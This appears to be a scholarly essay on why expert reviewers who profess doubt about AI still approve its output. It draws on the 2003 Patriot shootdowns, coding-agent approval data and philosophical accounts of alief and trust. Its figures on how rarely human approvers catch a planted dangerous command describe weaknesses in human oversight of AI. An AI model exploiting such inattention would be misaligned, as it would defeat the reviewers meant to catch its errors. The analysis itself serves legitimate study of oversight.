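# Implicit trust in AI among expert reviewers who say they doubt it

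## The question: doubting an AI system and deferring to it anyway

In human review of AI output, a person accepts, corrects or rejects what an AI system produces. Hospitals, software companies and armies use it as a safeguard. The reviewers are often experts, and many of them say they doubt the system they are checking. Research on automation, beginning with aircraft cockpits, has found that people who supervise machines tend to follow them even when evidence in plain view contradicts the machine. It is less clear whether reviewers who doubt the machine also do this and, if they do, whether it reveals a trust they would deny having.

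### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Writers on the subject often illustrate it with two accidents from the invasion of Iraq. Patriot, a US Army air defence system, tracks airborne objects by radar, classifies them by computer and fires missiles at those it classifies as threats. In March and April 2003, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) write in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* that the operators complied with the system's classifications although they had observed that the system was unreliable. The investigations support only part of this account. If all of it were true, the accidents would be a very clear case of people doubting a machine and obeying it anyway.

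An RAF Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot crew saw it displayed as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. According to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the crew queried the aircraft's identification transponder but got no reply because it had a fault. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire, and they shot the aircraft down. Had they waited, the system would probably have reclassified it as its flight path changed. The inquiry blamed, among other things, classification criteria that were far too broad, missing communications equipment that left the crew without a wider picture of the airspace, and the practice of training crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The summary does not mention any doubt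 on the crew's part. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports a compatible verdict from US Central Command, whose investigators found that the crew had followed existing procedures and found no negligence.

The Army's own human-factors study, led by the engineering psychologist John Hawley, supports the same conclusion. Hawley had access to the classified reports of the Army's boards of inquiry, and *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) describes a culture of "trusting the system without question". Operational tests had shown that Patriot misclassified aircraft, but training and procedures never reflected the finding, and users still believed that the system would not confuse aircraft with missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, likewise found that operators "were trained to trust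 the system's software". They trusted it in a war with roughly 4,000 friendly sorties for every enemy missile engaged. Both sources describe people who trusted the system and would have said so.

Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2004 paper by the engineer Mary Cummings as their source for the doubt in the story. Her later article, *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006), draws on an Army command's report to describe displays that were confusing and often incorrect, and operators who had too little training and only ten seconds to veto the computer. According to *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War*, the Arms Control Association's summary of the same report, Patriot radars malfunctioned regularly until two days before the invasion. None of this establishes that the crews who fired had concluded the system was unreliable.

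Better evidence of doubt comes from Robert Riggs, a Dallas television reporter who travelled with the battalion that later hit the F/A-18. In *Blue On Blue*, Riggs (2004) describes weeks of false missile tracks on the battalion's screens. Once, an employee of Raytheon, the manufacturer, burst into the command post shouting at the soldiers not to shoot, and they told Riggs that they had nearly brought down a Navy jet. CBS News' *The Patriot Flawed?* quotes an Army report of "spurious" missile tracks at various Patriot sites. Battle logs quoted in *"Hundreds" of Patriot False Alarms* (2004), a Military.com article, show that about twelve hours before the Tornado was hit, a battery automatically fired at a nonexistent target before its crew could override the launch.

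Some crews had reason to doubt Patriot, and some did doubt it, but what they did next doesn't fit the popular version well. Riggs's sources say the track on the screen on the night of 2 April looked unlike any of the false ones. It had a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact on the battery's own position. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes Central Command's finding that operators at two batteries and a command centre grew "increasingly confident" as their reports agreed. That agreement was weaker evidence than it looked, since all of it came from Patriot equipment, but the operators were still exercising a kind of judgement when they weighed it.

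It is unclear whether anyone meant to fire. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, explains that after the Tornado incident, commanders had put launchers on standby to get a "second look" before any launch. When the false track appeared, the officer directing the battalion's fire ordered the launchers to ready status, intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, in which the system fires unless someone stops it, and it fired. According to Central Command's summary, however, the command centre ordered the launch. The battalion's data recorders were not working, so the disagreement may never be settled.

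Meanwhile, officers at a battery about 100 miles to the south saw the symbol for a second F/A-18 change to a missile symbol. They had orders to launch but held fire to examine the flight data. The next day, the unit that had hit the first jet saw fifteen missile tracks at once. Its commanders had authority to shoot but did not, because they did not trust the system.

Riggs relies on unnamed sources for much of this, and the Defense Science Board warns that there is often too little data to establish exact causes. On the available record, though, the popular account is unsupported for the Tornado and doubtful for the F/A-18. Crews fired when they trusted the system and held back when they distrusted it and had time to look. The Patriot case is therefore good evidence that trained people over-rely on automation under time pressure, but poor evidence that they do so despite their own doubts.

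### What a reviewer does today

Most reviewers of AI output work in calmer conditions. A radiologist reading a mammogram may see the software's assessment beside the image, and signs a report that adopts, amends or ignores that assessment. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues in which wrong AI recommendations significantly lowered radiologists' accuracy at every level of experience, and less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow the AI. The advice plainly influenced experts, but we can't tell from that alone whether they would have called the software trustworthy.

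A coding agent is an AI system that runs commands and edits files by itself. A software engineer who works with one reviews its work at several points. The engineer may approve the agent's plan, then individual commands as it proposes them, and finally the pull request, which is the proposed change to the shared code. Pull requests can be large. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* quotes an engineer who started an agent at 10 p.m., let it run until 5 a.m. and had three pull requests waiting in the morning.

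Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of its requests for permission to act but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. The 97% shows little by itself, because most commands are harmless and deserve approval. In a more informative test with 1,053 paid professional testers, one request partway through each session was replaced by a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers caught it. The detection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests.

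Anthropic published these numbers to support replacing such approvals with an automated check, and the testers were not working on their own projects, where a careless click would have had consequences for them. Still, if more than four in five testers missed the command even early on, fatigue cannot be the whole explanation. Anthropic does not report how far the testers trusted the agent. The evidence repeatedly has this gap, with doubts recorded in one group of people and behaviour measured in another.

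### Trust, reliance, deference and automation bias

Everyday speech conflates trust and reliance, but the question cannot be stated properly without separating them. In *Trust in Automation* (2004), a review whose vocabulary much later work uses, Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent (a person or a machine) will help achieve one's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the system's output. Lee and See place the two in a sequence borrowed from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow.

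Workload, time, effort and confidence in one's own skill can keep people from acting on their trust or distrust, which is why Lee and See hold that trust guides reliance without completely determining it. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, and an engineer may distrust an agent but merge its code anyway because checking it would take all afternoon. A reviewer's approval rate is therefore not a direct measure of trust. Overtrust, in Lee and See's terms, is trust that exceeds what the system can do. Over-reliance is following the system's advice when it is wrong, which a person can do without overtrusting the system, and under-reliance is rejecting the advice when it is right.

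Deference is narrower than reliance. Radiologists defer to software when they drop their own view because the software's result differs, or when they never form a view. They have not deferred if they read the scan, reach a view and then find that the software's result matches. Deference is automatic when a person defers without deciding to and keeps doing so despite what they say they believe.

The standard definition of automation bias, which Jovchevski and colleagues take from a 1998 study of pilots by Mosier and colleagues, covers two kinds of error. A person makes an error of commission by following a wrong automated cue, and an error of omission by failing to act because the system gave no prompt. For example, a radiologist might accept a false alarm (commission) or overlook a tumour that the software left unmarked (omission). Either error counts as automation bias only if contrary evidence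 was available, because otherwise the person was merely misinformed.

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish a weak form of the bias, in which people never consult the contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which people are aware of that evidence and follow the machine anyway. They regard the strong form as true deference. A reviewer who doubts the system, sees that it is wrong and still approves its output would be the most striking case.

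### The argument in four premises

The suspicion that expert reviewers trust AI more than they admit can be set out as an argument:

1. Many expert reviewers sincerely doubt AI systems.
2. They still defer to those systems more than the evidence warrants.
3. This deference is automatic. They do not choose it.
4. It expresses a stored attitude of trust, and is more than inattention.

Therefore, changing what reviewers believe about AI will not repair review.

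The first premise has the most direct support, at least among programmers. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025), which presents a survey of more than 49,000 developers, reports that use of AI tools is rising while trust in their output falls. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) reports that 84% use the tools or plan to, 46% distrust their accuracy, 33% trust it, and 3% trust it highly. Experience seems to deepen the doubt. According to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping*, 20% of veteran developers "highly" distrust AI. The 84% and the 46% need not contradict each other, since it is sensible to use a tool one distrusts if one checks its work. But the premise also says that people doubt AI "sincerely", and that still needs support, because ticking "distrust" on a survey takes no effort.

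Each premise can hold while the next fails. Take a radiologist who says, and means, that the software is often wrong.

- Suppose she reads every scan herself and accepts the software's finding only where the image bears it out. She doubts the software and does not defer too much, so the first premise is true of her and the second false.
- Suppose instead that she has forty scans left and an hour to read them, and decides to take the software's word on any that look routine. Now she defers too much, but she has chosen to, and the third premise fails.
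- Or suppose that after some thousands of scans her hand moves to "accept" before she has thought about it, and would do the same with any form that is nearly always in order. Her deference is automatic, yet it contains no attitude towards AI, and the fourth premise fails.

Researchers on automation bias still disagree about the last of these possibilities, and Jovchevski and colleagues describe two camps. In 2000, Skitka and colleagues argued that the bias comes from saving mental effort, as people use the automated cue in place of a proper search for information. They found only a fairly weak link between errors of commission and the belief that computers make better decisions. In 2010, Parasuraman and Manzey described the bias as a conscious or unconscious response brought on by overtrust. The fourth premise needs something like a version of the second view in which trust survives in a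 person who says they doubt the system. The philosopher Tamar Gendler's notion of alief, an automatic response that can contradict belief, offers one account of how that could happen.

The argument also has a gap between its premises and its conclusion. A stored attitude might change slowly as beliefs change, in which case telling reviewers the truth about a system's errors would eventually work. The conclusion therefore also requires that the attitude be largely insulated from what the reviewer learns. However, the conclusion could still hold if the fourth premise were false. If the radiologist approves the system's output out of habit, a lecture on error rates may help her no more than it would help someone with a hidden faith in machines. The remedies differ, though. Habit calls for changes to the task, such as fewer approvals or ones that require a real answer. A hidden attitude might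 call for repeated experience of the system failing. If she chooses to defer because she has forty scans to read in one hour, she needs more time.

Institutions have mostly acted as though the question were settled. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, even though it has shown how badly people perform at approving commands. Both rely on the ability of a person who doubts the machine to catch its mistakes. US weapons policy has long required "positive human control" of systems like Patriot, but in Hawley's experience, officials have accepted little more than "a warm body" at the console as meeting that requirement.

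After 2003, the Army tried to change what its crews believed about Patriot. It accepted that the system is not always right, added oversight to firing decisions and taught trainees to question the system's classifications. Hawley reports that incidents like those of 2003 kept occurring in operational tests, particularly when events departed from the script. He attributes this to training that was still too short and to crews who changed jobs before they became proficient. If he is right, a lack of skill explains the incidents without any need to assume hidden trust.

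## Alief: automatic responses that contradict belief

On one common view in philosophy, believing something means being disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true. By that standard, a reviewer who calls an AI system unreliable but approves everything it produces really believes that the system is reliable. In *Alief and Belief*, Gendler (2007) avoids that conclusion by arguing that people also have a more primitive kind of mental state, alief, which can drive behaviour without desire and can contradict their sincere beliefs. If she is right, a reviewer whose doubts are genuine could still have a stored attitude of trust, as the fourth premise of the argument requires.

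### The Skywalk, the sugar and the wallet

The Grand Canyon Skywalk is a glass-floored walkway that extends 70 feet from the canyon's rim, about 4,000 feet above the ground. Gendler quotes a newspaper report about a visitor who clung to the glass wall with one hand and a security guard with the other, and did not dare move towards the transparent middle. Gendler infers that the visitors believe the walkway is safe, because nobody with real doubts about the glass would step onto it. But they also alieve something like "Not a safe place to be! Get off!!"

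In an experiment the psychologist Paul Rozin reported in 1986, participants watched sugar go into two bottles. They then chose which bottle to label as sugar and which to label as sodium cyanide, and attached the labels themselves. Afterwards they were reluctant to eat sugar from the bottle labelled cyanide, even though, Rozin reported, they knew this was foolish.

Gendler's other main example happened to her. On the way to a meeting in Baltimore, she discovered at the airport that she had left her wallet at home in New Haven. A friend at the meeting lent her some cash. As she thanked him and explained that she had no wallet, she was searching her bag for the wallet to put the money in.

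These people's beliefs are easy to establish. They state them without hesitation when asked, would bet on them, and draw conclusions from them. Some of their behaviour, puzzlingly, does not fit these beliefs.

Gendler rejects four ordinary explanations for why people act against their beliefs, including deception, self-deception and doubt. A card player with a winning hand may act against his beliefs to deceive his opponents, but Rozin's participants were not trying to fool anyone. Self-deceived people resist stating the belief that their behaviour contradicts, whereas visitors to the Skywalk will readily agree that the glass is safe. Doubt can make people waver, as when someone leaves an umbrella at home without being sure that it won't rain. But a person who had taken a small risk would feel relieved when nothing bad happened. In another of Rozin's tasks, people threw darts less accurately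 at photographs of faces they liked, and none of them felt relieved that the person in the photograph was unhurt.

Gendler says she was consciously thinking about having left her wallet in New Haven while she was searching for it. This is her answer to the remaining plausible explanation, that she had forgotten. It relies on her memory of a few seconds of her own thinking, so the wallet is the weakest of the three cases. It is also the case most like a reviewer approving a request out of habit.

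### What an alief consists of

Gendler defines a typical alief as "a mental state with associatively-linked content that is representational, affective and behavioral". On the Skywalk, the representation is the sight of a cliff edge, the affective part is fear, and the behavioural part is a readiness to step back. The three are linked by association, meaning that they tend to occur together because of past experience or evolution. Something in the person's surroundings or thoughts sets them off, whether or not the person is aware of it. Because the person is only readied to step back, they can alieve that they should retreat and still walk across.

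An alief is occurrent while the cluster is active, and dispositional when a person only has the tendency to respond this way to the right stimulus. Nearly everyone has a dispositional alief about vomit, for example, and it becomes occurrent when they see a realistic rubber imitation. A survey about AI might therefore reach reviewers when nothing is setting off their alief.

Gendler allows that some atypical aliefs may involve no obvious feeling, and that others may mainly sharpen or dull a person's attention. She also considers the objection that an alief is only a thought, a feeling and an impulse that occur together. She replies that needing three words to describe a state does not show that it has three parts. She suggests that aliefs may even come first, and that separate beliefs and desires develop out of them.

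Gendler's most distinctive claim is that alief does not involve accepting a proposition, meaning regarding it as true in some way. People who believe that a bottle contains cyanide regard this as actually true, while people who imagine it regard it as true within what they are imagining. Her evidence that alief requires neither is a follow-up experiment that Rozin and two colleagues published in 1990.

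The experimenter poured sugar from its commercial container into two bottles, and participants again attached the labels. One label read "sucrose, table sugar". The other read "not sodium cyanide, not poison" and had a skull and crossbones with the word "not" in front of it. The experimenter then stirred sugar from each bottle into a separate cup of soft drink. Participants were still quite reluctant to drink from the "not poison" cup, though somewhat less than in the original study.

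The participants did not believe that the cup contained cyanide, and the label prompted them to imagine that it contained none. Gendler concludes that the word "cyanide" set off its usual associations despite the "not", because an association can become active whatever attitude a person takes to its content. Two phrases that someone knows to be equivalent, such as "not poison" and "safe to consume", can therefore set off quite different aliefs, a feature she calls hyperopacity.

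One could object that a person must first picture cyanide to understand "not cyanide", and that this image causes the reluctance. Gendler replies, partly through rhetorical questions, that an image the person has already negated could hardly explain a present reluctance. But a mental image might well linger for a few seconds after someone has rejected its content, so the experiment doesn't completely rule out this explanation.

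If alief does not involve acceptance, that helps explain why correcting a person's beliefs may not change it. Someone who learns that a thing is false should stop believing it, but may go on alieving it. Gendler regards this as a failure of coherence, unlike imagining something false, which breaks no rule. People also cannot alieve at will. Their aliefs change through habituation, as when someone crosses the glass so often that the hesitation fades.

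Gendler also thinks that alief governs much of the behaviour that agrees with belief. She bases this on experiments in which subtle cues seemed to change how people behaved. In one, participants who had unscrambled sentences containing words such as "wrinkle" and "bingo" walked more slowly to the lift. She thought hundreds of studies had established the basic phenomenon beyond reasonable doubt. Other laboratories later failed to reproduce several of the best-known results, including the slow walking. This broader claim therefore now has much weaker support, but the Skywalk and sugar examples do not depend on it.

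### A reviewer's alief

Gendler does not discuss people who check machines' work. An alief of trust in AI is an extension of her model, and none of her evidence bears on it directly.

Suppose an engineer opens a change that a coding agent has written, with a summary explaining what it does. The engineer's alief has three parts: a representation of fluent, well-organised text without hedges, a feeling of ease, and a readiness to press "approve". In Gendler's style, the content would be something like "Reads well, sounds sure, approve." The association might have formed because, for most of the engineer's life, clear and confident explanations have tended to come from people who knew what they were talking about, and because most of the agent's earlier changes worked. The alief would be dispositional while the engineer complained over lunch about the agent's mistakes, and would become occurrent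 when the next change appeared on the screen.

The four explanations that Gendler rules out are much harder to rule out here. Experts may be deceiving others, since they may gain by sounding hard to impress and an employer may expect them to profess caution. Gendler's betting test would help, but surveys of developers don't ask anyone to bet. Experts may also be deceiving themselves. People who are proud of their judgement, or worried about their jobs, have a motive for thinking AI worse than their own experience suggests. If so, their approvals may be a better guide to what they believe than their complaints. Forgetting is also plausible. People in Gendler's cases hesitate while fully aware of the truth, but a reviewer on the sixtieth request of the afternoon may have forgotten the system's error rate, and a reminder might be enough to correct this.

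The biggest problem with applying alief to reviewers is that they are rarely certain the output in front of them is wrong. Gendler's hesitation on a glass bridge is strange because she is completely certain it will hold her. Suppose a reviewer thinks that an AI system makes a mistake one time in ten. The reviewer may reasonably call the system unreliable and still expect this particular answer to be right. Approving it unread may be careless about a serious risk, but it does not go against any of the reviewer's beliefs. Many of the developers who say in surveys that they distrust AI tools may be in this position.

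A proper counterpart of the Skywalk would need reviewers who believe that the specific output is wrong. An experimenter could truthfully tell them that every answer in a batch contains a serious error, and ask them only to press "reject" each time. Half of the answers would be polished and half clumsy. If reviewers were slower to reject the polished ones, or had to stop themselves from approving them, something like alief would be a reasonable explanation. A similar case outside the laboratory would be the strong form of automation bias, in which people follow a machine they know is wrong.

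Visitors to the Skywalk notice their fear because it obstructs what they want to do, but a feeling of ease does not obstruct a reviewer who wants to finish. Reviewers might therefore sincerely report that they feel no pull towards approval. A radiologist who overlooks a tumour that the software left unmarked has not been primed to make any particular movement, so the concept of alief covers such errors only if some aliefs work by dulling attention, a possibility Gendler mentions but does not develop.

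### Mandelbaum's dilemma

Eric Mandelbaum doubts that aliefs are a separate kind of mental state at all. Mandelbaum (2013), in *Against Alief*, begins with an ambiguity in the word "associative". The representation, the feeling and the readied action may merely be associated with one another, or the representation may itself consist of nothing but associations. A propositional content, such as "that is cyanide", has a structure that makes it true or false and allows it to serve as a premise in reasoning. A purely associative content, such as the idea of cyanide followed by the idea of danger, has no such structure. Gendler leaves both options open, and Mandelbaum argues that neither works:

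1. The representational content of aliefs is either propositional or purely associative.
2. If it is propositional, aliefs have no distinctive property that familiar states such as beliefs lack, so they are not a new kind of state.
3. If it is purely associative, aliefs cannot explain the cases that Gendler uses them to explain.
4. Therefore, there is little reason to add aliefs to the list of mental states.

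Mandelbaum defends the second premise by going through Gendler's definition of alief. A person who believes there is a tiger in the bed also feels fear and gets ready to run. Beliefs can be unconscious, events inside or outside the body can activate them, and they can be occurrent or dispositional. Many beliefs seem to involve no feeling, but Mandelbaum cites work suggesting that every concept carries a faint positive or negative charge, which helps people make choices, such as which coffee mug to pick, without deliberating. He admits that the evidence is still scant.

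The third premise rests on two arguments, the first of which concerns what Mandelbaum calls binding. Rozin's participants avoided one bottle, but not the window or the experimenter's forehead. If they had only thought of cyanide, then danger, then avoidance, nothing would have attached the avoidance to that bottle. Mandelbaum contrasts this with an experiment in which people holding warm coffee became friendlier in general, rather than towards the coffee. He argues that to avoid the bottle in particular, participants must have thought something like "that is dangerous cyanide", which is a proposition.

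The second argument concerns inference. Fans will pay more for clothing that a celebrity they admire has worn, but the premium shrinks if someone has washed it since. People have no bad associations with laundry that could cancel the good ones. They seem to reason, unconsciously, that the garment contains some essence of the celebrity and that washing removes it. Only a propositional state could serve as a premise here, and the fans would not admit to believing it.

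Gendler could reply that people have both aliefs and ordinary beliefs, and that they reason from the beliefs. Mandelbaum anticipates this reply. He argues that participants would probably predict that other people will also avoid the cyanide label, and that they could not derive this prediction from their belief that both bottles are harmless. His argument is unconvincing, because anyone who knows that people are squeamish could make the prediction without believing there was any poison, though the laundered clothing is harder for Gendler to explain.

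To explain binding, a defender of alief could draw on *Gendler on alief* (Nagel, 2011), which observes that the parts of an alief seem to occur in a causal order, with the sight of the drop producing the anxiety, which then contributes to the hesitation. Similarly, the participant is looking at the bottle when the fear arises, and the fear interrupts the movement towards it. Directing the avoidance at the right object may therefore not require a sentence-like thought.

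Mandelbaum thinks Gendler's most promising reply is to accept that aliefs have propositional content but argue that they respond to evidence differently from beliefs. She would then need a case in which new evidence changes someone's belief but not their alief about the same matter. Mandelbaum warns that this distinction is not sharp, since beliefs can also resist evidence. People sometimes become more confident in a view after reading mixed evidence about it, and members of doomsday cults have become more committed after the predicted day passed.

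### Rival explanations of the same behaviour

Mandelbaum suspects that the cases attributed to alief involve ordinary beliefs that people hold unconsciously and acquired without reasoning. On that account, a sceptical reviewer has contradictory beliefs about whether the AI is reliable. A related idea is that beliefs are fragmented, with one set active when a reviewer answers a survey and another when the reviewer is working through a queue. In either case, the belief that the AI is reliable ought to affect the reviewer's other decisions, which a mere habit of pressing "approve" would not do. For example, the reviewer would set aside too little time for checking, or treat one AI result as grounds for accepting another.

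Gendler compares alief with an older idea, the philosopher H. H. Price's "half-belief". Price's example is a man who steps into a muddy street to avoid walking under a ladder, but walks under it without any unease when he is about to miss a train. Gendler accepts that superstition about ladders may work this way, but denies that fear of glass bridges does. She says she would shudder even if she had to cross one to rescue her child. If reviewers' deference to AI comes from half-belief, it should disappear when the stakes are obviously high, whereas if it comes from an alief, they should still feel the pull to defer, though they may manage to resist it.

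Eric Schwitzgebel's notion of in-between belief makes it unnecessary to decide what the person really thinks. It covers attitudes that are, in words Gendler quotes, "not quite accurately describable as believing that P", and not quite describable as failing to believe it either. Gendler sets the notion aside because her subjects have no doubts about the facts, but it better suits cases like Madva's example of Madeleine, who reads about the good deeds of a man called Bob and says she finds him agreeable. Meanwhile, a computer flashes words like "death" and "hate" before each photo of him, too briefly for her to notice. If she interviewed Bob for a job, she would sit further away and make less eye contact.

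One might say that Madeleine is disposed to praise Bob and to keep her distance from him, and that there is no further fact about whether she likes him. Similarly, a reviewer might be disposed to criticise AI in conversation, approve its work quickly, and check it carefully when reminded. Few predictions follow from this view alone, but it undermines any test meant to reveal what reviewers really think of AI, because there may be no further fact to find.

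Levy's Brains blog post *Implicit attitudes and moral responsibility* takes a position between Gendler's and Mandelbaum's. He agrees that mere association cannot explain the laundered clothing case, but he thinks automatic attitudes take part in too few of the inferences that beliefs support to count as beliefs. He points out that the "not" on Rozin's label made no difference to them. He calls them patchy endorsements because they represent the world as being a certain way but respond only to some kinds of evidence, including some that should not count.

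If reviewers have patchy endorsements about AI, a notice that an answer may be inaccurate could fail in the same way as the "not poison" label. Levy also holds that these attitudes usually tip decisions in which the reasons are closely balanced. He notes that in hiring studies, people choose a man over a woman and cite his qualifications, but still choose the man when the experimenter swaps the qualifications. By analogy, reviewers would approve borderline output and give respectable reasons for it. That would not explain why most of Anthropic's testers missed the dangerous command, since many of them probably never considered it.

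Philosophers still disagree about whether such states are beliefs. A commenter on Levy's post mentions a 2002 theory that explains some of these inference-like patterns by association alone, but Levy doubts that it covers all the data. In *A patchier picture still*, Stammers (2017) objects that there is no gap of the kind Levy needs between implicit attitudes and ordinary beliefs, because many implicit attitudes respond to evidence and some ordinary beliefs respond to it rather poorly.

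Nagel questions the assumption that automatic responses are less in touch with reality than considered judgement. In a gambling experiment, players chose cards from four decks, two of which gave large early gains but lost money overall. Players began to favour the good decks, and to sweat slightly when about to choose from a bad one, before they reported any feeling about which were better. By about the 50th card they had a hunch, and by about the 80th most could explain it. Critics later argued that crude questioning had hidden how much the players knew early on. Even so, Nagel says, the players did not need to reach an explicit judgement to choose well.

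A reviewer's readiness to approve could likewise be a fair summary of a system's record, and more accurate than a general opinion picked up from colleagues. But a card pays out immediately, whereas a reviewer who wrongly approves something may never find out. The automatic response would then reflect a record that omits many of the failures.

Stated attitudes can also be unreliable. Nagel describes a classic experiment in which people did an hour of tedious work and then told someone else, for money, that it had been enjoyable. Those paid one dollar later rated the work more favourably than those paid twenty, apparently because they needed to justify what they had said. In a later study using a similar method, people's stated attitudes shifted but their automatic ones did not. Nagel suggests that small social rewards for voicing an opinion might have a similar effect. In a profession that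 admires scepticism, people might come to believe doubts they first expressed because they were expected to.

Brownstein and Madva (2012), in *The Normativity of Automaticity*, share some of Nagel's concern. They find alief a promising idea but think Gendler overstates how insensitive it is to norms. If automatic responses can be better or worse suited to a situation, then a radiologist's unease about a scan that the software has passed may be a skilled response that training could improve.

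Nagel also doubts that alief operates without desire. Perhaps the Skywalk visitor's desire for self-preservation is so strong that the mere appearance of danger triggers it. The equivalent for a reviewer would be a strong wish to finish, which doesn't depend on any attitude towards AI.

Her last example is spider phobia. People with the phobia are as likely as anyone else to call it irrational. A 2003 study that used the Implicit Association Test, among other measures, also found no significant difference between phobic and non-phobic people in their automatic associations between spiders and bad things, though one might expect phobic people's associations to be unusually strong. The researchers concluded that nearly everyone has the negative response and that phobic people fail to override it. Nagel thinks Gendler could accept this, but would then have to explain when belief takes over from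 alief, which she largely leaves open. Similarly, two reviewers might feel the same pull to approve, but only one might resist it.

### Trust as an unquestioning attitude

*Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, by Nguyen, offers an account that, unlike those above, was designed to explain trust, and it fits the sceptical reviewer surprisingly well. Lee and See treat trust as an expectation, while Nguyen describes one important form of it as a disposition to stop asking whether a thing will do its job. This disposition has two tiers. The person is disposed to accept immediately that the thing will do its job, and also to deflect questions about whether to accept it.

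People can rely on something without trusting it in this sense. A walker crossing a muddy field full of gopher holes relies on the ground but tests every step. On a pavement, the same walker thinks about other things and continues to do so after meeting one uneven slab. Nguyen also describes a neutral state, in which a person may not be asking questions but would not resist asking them if something came up.

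His most relevant example is Esi, a researcher who studies how fallible memory is. She freely admits that her memory is as fallible as anyone's. But she still trusts it if she does not question what she remembers about breakfast or the time of her doctor's appointment. A person can constantly question whether a source is reliable in general without ever questioning what it is reporting now.

A reviewer could be in the same position. An engineer might believe that coding agents often make mistakes, say so in every survey, and still accept each change without questioning it. This would be trust in Nguyen's sense, and it would not require a hidden belief or an alief. It would not be a contradiction either, since "this system is often wrong" does not imply "this answer is wrong". Stack Overflow's question is about accuracy in general, so the answers provide little evidence about whether developers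 question the code in front of them.

Nguyen also explains why reasons alone may not produce trust or remove it. Novice climbers may know that modern ropes don't break in normal use and still be unable to stop worrying. One training method has them fall onto the rope repeatedly until they are bored and the worry fades. Nguyen himself lost trust in other drivers after one hit his car head-on. He says that his opinion of the average driver's goodwill did not change, and he relied on other drivers as much as before, but he could no longer stop being suspicious of them. By analogy, experiencing one serious AI failure might reduce a reviewer's trust more than any number of published error rates.

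Nguyen's account does not settle whether a given reviewer trusts the AI, because a hurried reviewer may leave many questions unasked only for lack of time. To distinguish trust from the neutral state, one would have to give the reviewer time and a small reason for suspicion. A reviewer who then brushed the suspicion aside probably trusted the AI in Nguyen's sense, while one who started checking did not.

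This kind of trust is also not a defect in general. Nguyen argues that people with limited minds could not function if they constantly questioned their memory, tools and colleagues. The problem is specific to reviewers, because their job is to ask the questions that trust leads people to stop asking.

### Which disagreements matter for review

Much of the dispute about what to call these states makes no practical difference to a hospital or a software company. Even if Mandelbaum is right that they are unconscious beliefs, a lecture on error rates might not change them, because he thinks beliefs often resist evidence too. Stammers and Levy disagree about the boundary between beliefs and other states, but a manager could not tell from a reviewer's approvals which of them was right.

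A reviewer who is merely uncertain should check more after learning that a system's error rate is 20% rather than 5%. Gendler and Nguyen both give reasons to expect that the figure alone may do little to change automatic trust, and that repeatedly seeing the system fail would do more. Nagel's examples also suggest that automatic responses change with experience. An experiment could compare the two kinds of evidence by telling some reviewers about the errors and letting others encounter them.

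What an employer should measure depends on whether reviewers differ in the strength of their automatic trust in AI or in their control over it. If they differ mainly in control, as people seem to in their reactions to spiders, a test of automatic attitudes would not identify the reviewers who are likely to approve bad output.

Under the binding argument, stored trust in AI would have to attach to AI in particular, whereas an association between fluent text and approval would apply to any fluent text, whoever wrote it. Researchers could test for this difference by giving reviewers identical flawed work, attributed to an AI system in some cases and to a human colleague in others. If reviewers approved both equally often, that would count against the fourth premise, because they would be responding to the polish of the work or approving it out of habit.

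## Automatic deference and reasoned reliance

A reviewer who doubts an AI system can still have good reason to agree with it, so some of the deference that worries people can be explained without alief or hidden trust. Anyone who claims that reviewers defer too much, or automatically, therefore has to compare them with a reviewer who doubts the system but agrees with it when there is good reason to.

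### When a doubter should agree

Suppose a radiologist uses software to help her sort scans by whether they show a tumour, and half of them do. The software is right 80% of the time, her own first impression is right 75% of the time, and their errors are independent.

They disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong. The software is right and she is wrong on 0.8 × 0.25 = 20% of scans, and the reverse happens on 0.2 × 0.75 = 15%. When they disagree, the probability that the software is right is therefore

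0.8 × 0.25 / (0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.75) = 0.57.

If she knows nothing else about the scan, she should accept the software's answer while still believing that it is wrong one time in five. Over 100 scans, this gives her 80 right answers instead of 75, but she also abandons a correct impression 15 times. Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote to *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse* that what researchers call "misuse" of automation can occur even when a person uses it optimally.

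Usually she will know more. Perhaps her impressions are 90% reliable on the clear half of the scans and 60% reliable on the murky half, which still averages 75%. When she and the software disagree, the software is right 31% of the time on clear scans and 73% of the time on murky ones. If she keeps her own answer on clear scans and accepts the software's on murky ones, she gets 85% right, more than either would alone.

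Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues draw the same distinction in general terms in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023). If a system's errors are random and undetectable, people should always follow whichever is more accurate, the system or themselves. Judging case by case helps only when the errors have a pattern that people can learn to spot. In *Adapting to the algorithm* (2022), Liang, Sloane and colleagues found in experiments that direct comparisons between an algorithm's accuracy and people's own encouraged this selective reliance.

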